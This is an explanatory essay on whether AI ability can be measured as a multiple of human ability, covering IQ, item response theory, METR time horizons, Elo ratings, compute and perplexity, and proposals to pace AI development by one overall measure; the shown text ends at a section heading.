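# Measuring AI against human ability, and whether such measures can show when an AI becomes dangerous

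## What a single number for intelligence would have to do

Researchers try to measure how far artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform below or above people. They base these measures on exam scores, the time people need for the same tasks, or the share of people who can do the tasks at all. Companies quote the results, and forecasters extend them into the future. Some people would write the measures into law, requiring a developer to stop, or at least add safeguards, once a system passes a certain score.

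People often talk publicly about AI as if such a measure already existed. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told South Korea's president that advanced AI will be "10,000 times smarter than us", according to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). Quartz reports that he expects human-level AI to be one to ten times smarter than humans. He spoke of a factor of a thousand, however one defines it, in a podcast interview recounted in *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

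Suppose someone uses the lowest of these figures and calls an AI ten times smarter than a human. It is unclear what facts would make the statement true, or whether a listener who accepted it would know anything about how dangerous the AI is. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, compares such claims to saying that something "moved 5". Without a unit, nobody can check that statement or use it to enforce a speed limit. "Ten times" needs a zero point as well as a unit, because multiples are measured from zero.

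### Order, difference and ratio

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A British scientific committee had spent seven years on whether anyone can measure sensations such as loudness, and its members ended about as divided as they began. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, answered that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. In one of his examples, mineral hardness, a higher number means a harder stone but does not show how much harder it is. An interval scale also makes differences comparable, because one unit is the same amount everywhere on the scale. Only a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, gives "twice as much" a meaning.

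Temperature shows the difference. Celsius is an interval scale, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, a ratio of 1.36. The factor of two comes from the convention of putting zero at the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest temperature that physics allows, so its ratios are meaningful. On it the two temperatures are 283.15 and 293.15, which makes the second about 3.5% hotter.

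Stevens also gave a test for telling the scales apart, based on which changes to the numbers leave them just as useful. If adding a constant to every number loses nothing, the scale is not a ratio scale. If squaring every number also loses nothing, it is not an interval scale either, and only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

On a logarithmic scale, each equal step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. Adding ten decibels always multiplies sound power by ten, so adding twenty multiplies it by a hundred. Such scales suit quantities that range very widely, but Stevens allowed them only for quantities that can be measured on a ratio scale, because each step represents a ratio. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) builds a logarithmic scale from the share of the world's population that could answer a question.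 If the factor is ten, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. A share of people has a true zero, so it meets Stevens's condition. The scale measures how rare success is, which may not be the same thing as intelligence.

Only some human abilities have a natural ratio scale, on which "twice as good" has a clear meaning. A footnote to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a sprinter twice as good as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about five seconds, whereas it is much less clear what a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would look like. Most people would still readily rank Zidane above an ordinary professional. Human intelligence seems to be more like football in this respect, even after more than a century of testing.

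### How a person gets an IQ

An intelligence test consists of questions, which testers call items, of varied difficulty. *Binet's Error*, a paper on the legacy of the early test-maker Alfred Binet, describes the simplest way to measure an item's difficulty, which is to count how often people get it right. This works because items that most people find hard are hard in a fairly stable way.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on very different ones. For example, people who know many words are, on average, better at number puzzles and at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, usually written *g*, which is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The pattern is an empirical finding about people, and whether AI models show a similar factor has to be tested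 separately. *g* is also not the same as an IQ score. The psychologist Haier (2014) explains in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that tests estimate *g*, some better than others.

To calculate an IQ, the tester counts a person's right answers, ranks that count among people of the same age, and finds the point on a bell curve with the same rank. By convention the curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so about 68% of people score between 85 and 115. Some tests have used a standard deviation of 16, according to *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a review of studies of a metabolic disorder. A person two standard deviations above average would score 132 on those tests instead of 130.

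A bigger change of convention makes the arbitrariness easier to see. The last column below keeps every rank the same but sets the mean to 500 and the standard deviation to 100.

| IQ | Share of people who score at least this high | Same rank, mean 500 and standard deviation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 500 |
| 115 | 16% | 600 |
| 130 | 2.3% | 700 |
| 145 | 0.13% | 800 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 833 |

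An IQ of 150 is 50% higher than the average score. On the other convention, the same person's score is 67% higher than average, and on a scale with a mean of zero the percentage is undefined. The fact about the person is their rank, roughly one in 2,300, while the percentages depend on the choice of scale. Haier makes the same point about a score of 130, which puts someone in the top 2% but does not make them 30% smarter than average.

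It is less clear whether even the differences between scores mean anything. Haier calls IQ an interval scale, but he also writes that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as one from 133 to 136, as it would be on an interval scale. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of how schools diagnose learning disabilities, treats the scores as ordinal at best. The stricter reading seems right. The equal spacing between 100, 115 and 130 comes from the bell curve that test-makers chose, not from any finding that each 15 points represents the same amount of intelligence.

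IQ scores are still useful, and Haier stresses that they predict many things outside the test room. Stevens saw a "pragmatic sanction" for treating ordinal scores as though their intervals were equal, because the practice often leads to fruitful results. He also thought psychologists could do without a definition of zero intelligence. They can, unless they want to make claims about multiples, such as that one person is twice as intelligent as another, which require a ratio scale with a true zero. Haier knew of no such scale for intelligence. He was interested in the psychologist Arthur Jensen's proposal to time people's responses in milliseconds, which does give a ratio scale. But response times measure speed, so reacting twice as fast doesn't by itself show that a person is twice as intelligent.

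AI systems now take these tests too. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on an unpublished IQ test run by the site Tracking AI, the first model to pass 130 there, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Fewer than one person in a hundred scores that high. A person's score of 136 would support guesses about how well they read, plan and learn a new job, because those abilities are correlated among people. Making the same guesses about an AI system requires separate evidence that its test score is related to those abilities. ETtoday cautioned that the score does not cover factual accuracy, tool use or planning long tasks.

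The IQ scale is undefined far above the human range. By the bell-curve conversion, the best scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and no higher score corresponds to a rank. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455. He wrote that nobody would know what such an AI could do, and that it might have special-purpose tricks for IQ questions and little else.

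### Inferring ability from right and wrong answers

Modern testing of people, and increasingly of AI, uses a method that does not start from ranks. Item response theory is a family of statistical models in which the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. A common form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

P is the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly. C is the test-taker's ability and D is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, a, determines how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a = 1, the chance is 88% when ability is 2 units above the difficulty and 27% when it is 1 unit below.

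C is a latent trait, an ability that can't be observed directly and is inferred from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume, warns against confusing it with the percentage of correct answers. An item's difficulty should likewise not be confused with its failure rate. If nine models in ten fail an item, it may be hard, or the ten models may have been weak, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes. Researchers therefore collect the results of many models on many items and use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results.

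The formula gives differences in ability a definite meaning. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and with a = 1 each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7 on every item. An AI could therefore be exactly ten times better than a human in the sense of having ten times the odds of success, which is a lead of 2.3 units. Where the human succeeds 50% of the time, the AI succeeds 91% of the time. Where the human manages 1%, the AI manages 9%, and where the human manages 99%, the AI manages 99.9%. A tester could check this claim, but it is much weaker than "ten times smarter" suggests, and it depends on every item having the same slope. On items with a = 2, the same lead multiplies the odds by a hundred.

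The abilities still do not form a ratio scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so by Stevens's test a model with C = 4 is not twice as able as one with C = 2. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes gives the same predictions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use the formula to compute a capability index, which is one number from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. They fix the zero point by convention, setting the difficulty of one chosen benchmark to zero. They acknowledge that a single number does not cleanly capture what a model can do, but use one for simplicity.

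### Order, size and harm

The claim about the AI that is ten times smarter combines three separate questions: whether anyone can rank AI systems and people by ability, whether anyone can measure the size of the gaps between them, and whether the resulting measure predicts harm.

A measure can meet one of these requirements without meeting the next. Mineral hardness is only an ordinal scale, but it correctly predicts which stone will scratch which. Response time has a true ratio scale, yet a regulator could learn almost nothing from it alone about whether a system could help someone break into a power grid. So showing that AI scores have no true unit does not show that they are useless as a warning, and a better unit would not make them useful as one. Bostrom doubted that even a sound cross-species test would help much here, since a superhuman score would still leave open what the AI could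 achieve in the world.

Harm need not rise steadily with ability. Hernandez-Orallo (2017) argued in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* that the nearer danger lies in autonomous systems with too little intelligence, such as a cleaning robot that comes across a gun and can't work out what to do about it. Concern about very able systems also doesn't require a single scale. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued against Bostrom that intelligence is not a well-defined, one-dimensional quantity. MIRI replied that one can restate the worry in terms of programming ability and other specific skills, and that this makes it stronger, if anything.

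A forecast of harm also has to distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do when it tries, from propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice. The two need different mathematics because more ability never hurts in the formula above, but a tendency such as risk aversion can be too weak or too strong for the job. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore places each tendency on a scale from −3 to +3 and gives each test item a lower and an upper bound. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which covers biases, personality-like traits and the values a system acts on, found that adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions of how AI systems perform.

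The distinction between what a model can do and what it does probably matters even more for harm. A model that could write a working computer virus but nearly always refuses may do less damage than a weaker one that tries whenever asked. But someone can retrain or trick the capable model into complying, which is one reason most proposals for limits start from capability.

People who have thought about such limits answer the three questions differently and fall roughly into four camps. Some think one overall measure, despite its faults, tracks ability well enough to base a limit on. Others, including Hernandez-Orallo, see ability as a profile of many strengths and weaknesses that no single quantity can represent. A third camp would tie safeguards to particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than to overall ability. The fourth camp doubts that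 anyone can say in advance which level is safe, whatever the measure.

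## Proposals to measure AI as a multiple of human ability

A limit on overall ability needs a unit, and most proposed units come from human performance. Another possible unit is the percentage of questions a model gets right on a benchmark, but that depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) made by Meta, which answered 62% of one set of questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would lower its accuracy to below 40% without any change to the model. Benchmarks also stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and a score on the old benchmark isn't directly comparable with a score on its harder replacement.

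A human unit avoids both problems. If a skilled programmer needs four hours for a task, it remains a four-hour task whichever models attempt it or benchmarks include it. Regulators and the public also have some idea of what a person can do in four hours, but not of what a score of 62% means. Romero and colleagues compare the approach to horsepower, James Watt's unit for comparing very different sources of power. Horsepower stayed useful long after engines became more powerful than any horse, so a unit based on people might work beyond the human range too. But horsepower stayed useful because the power of horses adds up, so a 200-horsepower engine can do the work of 200 horses. Whether human abilities add up in this way is much less clear.

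A human unit also requires roughly the same things to be hard for AI systems and people, and to a useful extent they are. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate how much each of 16,108 questions required of 18 abilities and other demands, using descriptions that people can understand and apply. A statistical model then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. Given one question that a language model got right and one that it got wrong, the statistical model rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84% of the time. The figure was 75% on benchmarks that weren't used to fit the statistical model, compared with 50% for guessing.

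### How few people could do it

Zhou and colleagues call their scales ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. Eleven of the 18 cover cognitive abilities: attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming new concepts, spotting relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The other two are atypicality (how unusual a question is) and volume (based on how long a competent person would need to answer it).

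Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 and above". On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues noticed in education statistics that success became about ten times rarer with each level, and they used that factor as a rule of thumb for all 18 scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. That score depends only on the model's own answers, so it does not change when better models arrive.

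Romero and colleagues tested the factor of ten against human exam results. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and the base, B, is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10 and a world population of about 8.2 billion, the levels work out as follows.

| Share of people who succeed | Number of people | Level |
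|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | 1 |
| 1% | 82 million | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | 6 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 9 |
| Only the best person alive | 1 | 9.9 |
| Nobody | 0 | undefined |

Like IQ, the scale has no data above the best human. A task slightly too hard for the best person alive and a task far beyond all of humanity both have a p of zero, so the formula gives them the same result. Someone could write descriptions for levels 10 and 11, but no human result could show whether those levels were in the right place.

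Going up two levels means that success is 100 times rarer, not that ability is 100 times greater. For example, if men's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 171 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, 1% of men are taller than 187 cm and one in 10,000 is taller than 197 cm. Men above the second height are 100 times rarer than men above the first, but the second height is only 5% greater.

Nobody has ever given an exam to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had to estimate p. They started from five sets of human results:

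- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, a maths and science test for younger schoolchildren
- ICAR, a free reasoning test that nearly 97,000 people took in its original study, about three-quarters of them in the United States
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a British health study of people aged 40 to 69
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States answered

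They then asked language models to convert each success rate into a worldwide rate. For example, 19% of the PISA students worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The prompt described the students and asked the model to estimate what percentage of all people alive in 2025 would succeed, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting and health.

Since the true worldwide rates are unknown, Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller extrapolation, from one group of test-takers to everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the estimates of five language models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for assuming that everyone performs like the group. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, about the same as the 13 points for that assumption. For a cluster of countries that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, the estimates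 had almost no correlation with the real results. Extrapolating to all of humanity, including babies and people with dementia, is a larger step than any of these, so the worldwide figures deserve little confidence for now.

The results also suggest that a single factor of ten does not fit every scale. The best-fitting base was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge, 1.7 for quantitative reasoning and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Going from level 1 to level 5 would therefore make success about a million times rarer on the volume scale but only two and a half times rarer on the spatial one. The slope for modelling other minds was negative, probably because there were too few hard questions. Romero and colleagues recommend recalibrating the scales before comparing levels across them.

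Zhou and colleagues designed ADeLe as a ratio scale, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3. If the levels represent rarity, the ratio between two levels depends on who is counted in the population. Suppose half of humanity is too young or too ill to answer any of the questions. If testers leave that half out, the share of people who can answer each question doubles and every level falls by 0.3. Levels 6 and 3 become 5.7 and 2.7, and the ratio between them rises from 2 to 2.1. By Stevens's test, a scale whose zero can shift like this can show how far apart two levels are, but not how many times greater one is than the other.

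### How long a person would need

Working time has a true zero that doesn't depend on a population. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used working time to define an AI's "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

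METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. The curve has the same form as the item response formula:

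P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope, a, sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms and a slope of 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 24 minutes.

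A doubling of the horizon means that the model now does as well on tasks of a given length as it used to do on tasks half as long. It does not mean that the model works twice as fast or for twice as long without help. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that its human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and that horizons in other kinds of work could be very different.

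Horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019 when METR measured OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in April 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the collection. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

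METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than twenty times o3's horizon.

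The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models after changing its set of tasks in January 2026, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's typical human time were wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours, which would matter a great deal if a law set its limit at 40 hours.

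Hours are a sound unit for the tasks, but they measure a model's ability only if difficulty for the model rises regularly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale also depends on people being able to finish the tasks. METR can use expert estimates where it has no reliable human times, but if people have failed to solve a problem for a century, experts could only guess how many hours it would take.

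### How many people it would take

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls a system a t-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. Many large projects are beyond any one person, however long that person works, so he also defines a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats n experts working together for time t. These definitions are more demanding than a time horizon of the same length, because the system has to outperform the experts, and across most kinds of mental work rather than just software.

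A step on this scale means beating a team with twice as many people or twice as much time, but the two are not interchangeable. Suppose one system beats an expert working for a year, and another beats 250 experts working for a day. Both have outdone about one working year of labour, but the definition does not rank either system above the other.

Adding more people greatly improves results on some tasks but not on others. A thousand clerks can sort letters far faster than one clerk, but a thousand weak chess players together do not play as well as a champion. METR makes a related distinction when it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on them in parallel. "The equal of a thousand people" could therefore describe a calculator, a good project manager or a genius, so anyone using the phrase has to specify the work.

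Testing also becomes impossible as the number of people in the comparison grows. A tester could hire ten experts for a week, but could not hire eight billion people for a year to find out whether a system outperforms all of humanity.

### Winning by ten to one

Games offer a comparison that doesn't require anyone to measure the difficulty of a task. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

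expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. With a rating lead of 400, A is expected to score ten times as much as B, and with a lead of 800, a hundred times as much. This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of a test question, so again only differences are meaningful, and a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400.

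One advantage of Elo over rarity and working time is that it can measure ability above the best human's. Chess programs can play each other, and a program that beats every person can still lose to a better program. The comparison with people then becomes indirect. If program A beats the world champion ten to one and program B beats program A ten to one, the formula predicts that B would beat the champion a hundred to one, but this is an extrapolation until B and the champion play each other.

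The size of the lead also depends on the contest. If one player wins 60% of games against another and there are no draws, that player leads by about 70 points. If the two play matches of 25 games instead, the stronger player wins about 85% of the matches, which is a lead of nearly 300 points. The lead grows without either player improving, because longer contests leave less room for luck. In noughts and crosses, any careful player can force a draw, so a superintelligent player could gain no lead over a careful child.

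Public leaderboards now use similar ratings for language models, by showing people two answers and asking which they prefer. Odds of ten to one mean that one model gets ten times as many votes as the other, not that its answers are ten times better. The leaderboards include no human contestants, so the ratings don't compare the models with human ability.

### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure in 2008 that could apply to any system with a goal. One lists all the outcomes that could have happened, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and finds the share that are at least as good as what the system achieved. Its "optimization power" is

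bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

Each additional bit halves the size of the target. A system that achieves a one-in-a-thousand outcome has about 10 bits, and one that achieves a one-in-a-million outcome has about 20. The formula is the same as for rarity among people, but it uses possible outcomes instead of people, so the scale doesn't stop at the best human.

The measure also does not track what people find difficult. Opening a lock with a four-digit code is one outcome in 10,000, or 13.3 bits, and anyone who has been told the code can do it. Putting a shuffled pack of 52 cards into a fixed order takes about 226 bits, because the number of possible orders has 68 digits. A patient child can do that, while an engineer who finds the best of a million possible turbine designs scores only 20 bits. Yudkowsky distinguished bits from intelligence, which he described as efficient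 optimization across many domains. Measuring intelligence in that sense would also require ways to measure efficiency and the range of domains, which a count of bits does not provide.

### Computing power and the width of the human range

The most ambitious proposal treats intelligence as the logarithm of the computing power used to train a model, and involves almost no human test-takers. Its advocates usually mean effective compute, which also accounts for better training methods. The proposal has empirical support, because as effective compute multiplies, a model's success rate on a benchmark tends to rise along an S-shaped curve, and its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls steadily.

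A 2026 version of the argument converts compute into IQ. AI scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. The chance of answering a typical IQ test question correctly rises from 10% to 90% as the test-taker's IQ increases by about 50 points. If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, which may be more than physics and engineering allow.

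The argument is weakest where it treats the two curves as the same. Companies and researchers build benchmarks to be hard but not impossible for current models, and often mix easy and difficult questions so that the benchmark stays useful for longer. The width of the curve therefore partly reflects their choices. The direct evidence also suggests a lower figure. On the unpublished IQ test run by Tracking AI, the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or roughly 15 to 20 points a year. Supporters reply that models' uneven abilities slow the rise of the total score. They may be right, but they are then giving up the idea that one number captures models' progress.

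The exchange rate between IQ points and compute determines how wide the human range is. At 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, the distance from an IQ of 55 to one of 145 corresponds to about 60 times as much compute. At 15 to 20 points, it corresponds to between 30,000 and a million times as much. Human brains differ far less than this in size or energy use, so the figures can only describe how much compute it would take to train comparable AI models.

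Bostrom and Yudkowsky have argued that the range of human ability is narrow and that AI could pass through it without slowing down. The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that the range may be much wider. Chess supports Alexander's view, since programs were beating amateurs in the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. However, this is evidence from one game in one period of computing, and the range could be different for other abilities. The disagreement matters because a narrow range would leave little time between an AI that matches an ordinary person and one that outperforms everybody.

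### What "10,000 times smarter" could mean

Masayoshi Son claimed that AI will be 10,000 times smarter than people, without giving a unit. The scales above can supply one, but "10,000 times" means very different things depending on which is used.

| Quantity | What a factor of 10,000 would mean |
|---|---|
| Rarity among people | Doing what only one person in 10,000 can do, as 820,000 people alive today could |
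| Working time | Completing tasks of 10,000 hours, or about five working years, instead of one hour |
| Number of people | Doing the work of 10,000 people, where that work can be divided |
| Winning odds | A lead of 1,600 Elo points, about what a world chess champion has over a modest club player |
| Possible outcomes | Hitting a target 10,000 times smaller, such as opening a lock with a four-digit code |
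| Effective compute | Four more tenfold increases, worth between 60 and 200 IQ points at the rates above |

Chess programs already exceed human ability, and people don't generally regard them as a threat to civilisation. There would be more reason for concern about an AI that could do five years of skilled work on its own.

A multiple can be precise when it is reported with its unit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a clear example, though it compares two AI models rather than an AI with a person. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on speeding up training software. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

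That figure, like every entry in the table, is a ratio of something a tester can count, and none of them is yet a ratio of intelligence. Calling Fable 5 "1.8 times as intelligent" as Opus 4.6 would require showing that a model's intelligence is proportional to the speed of the people who use it, rather than to, say, the logarithm of that speed, and that a similar advantage appears on other tasks. Rarity, hours, odds, bits and training compute all need the same kind of argument. So far only the IQ conversion has one, and that argument rests on the shape of two curves.

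## Limiting AI by one overall measure

One overall measure could be used to pace AI development, which means deliberately slowing it or halting it at agreed points. The basic case for this is that developers need only a number that tracks ability reliably, so that they can agree on a value and stop when they reach it. An ordinal scale, which ranks systems without showing how many times smarter one is than another, would be enough.

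In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down together. KIberblick noted in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) that this left open how to measure the pace. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors the company's progress.

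### How perplexity works

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text and code. Perplexity describes only the "base model" that this produces. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as correct answers to maths problems.

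To calculate it, developers use text that they kept out of the training data, so that the model can't succeed by memorising. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developers take the probability, p, that it gave to the token that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(p) over all tokens

perplexity = exp(loss)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss has several names, including pretraining loss, cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity. Suppose the model gave the right token probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 10% at four successive points. The four losses are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 0.83, so the perplexity is 2.3. The model was about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.3 equally likely options. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

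Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. The best code for a token with predicted probability p uses about −log₂(p) bits, so a model that assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next can compress the text into a smaller file. Pachocki therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor, and most other techniques as ways of using the resulting intelligence.

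A better compressor should have broader abilities because it has to learn harder patterns once the easy ones run out. A model can learn spelling and grammar early in training, and its remaining errors then depend more on what the text is about. Predicting the total at the bottom of an invoice requires adding up the items, and predicting the next line of a program requires working out what the program does. According to the software company Weights & Biases, the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 thought similarly. They believed that a model that predicts unseen data well has discovered structure in it, and that even a small improvement in loss can greatly change what the model can do. They preferred loss to benchmarks as a measure of progress.

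This is a good argument for a link between loss and ability, but it doesn't establish how much ability a given fall in loss represents. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult calculation, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. It has learned to do the calculation, yet its average loss falls by only 0.0045. Getting slightly better at guessing how programmers lay out their code could reduce a model's loss by more.

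### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019 and has tested every model from GPT-3.5 onwards on its own unpublished code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-3.5, which ran the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. overfeed.news reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, and the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

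Most of the recent improvement came within a single year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. Between those releases, some observers concluded that pretraining was yielding less and less improvement. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) described growing evidence that it might be "hitting a wall" and warned that laws built around pretraining could become outdated as companies turned to other methods. In his response to the new figures, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine learning author Sebastian Raschka took them as evidence against a plateau.

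*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take roughly three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

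The new rate rests on less than a year of models from one company. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, because OpenAI measures loss on code and recent models have trained on more of it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of test code is small. Models whose weights anyone can download provide some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured such models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the three results correlated strongly. That makes a large distortion less likely, though OpenAI's models may not show the same correlation.

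### What Pachocki wants developers to agree on

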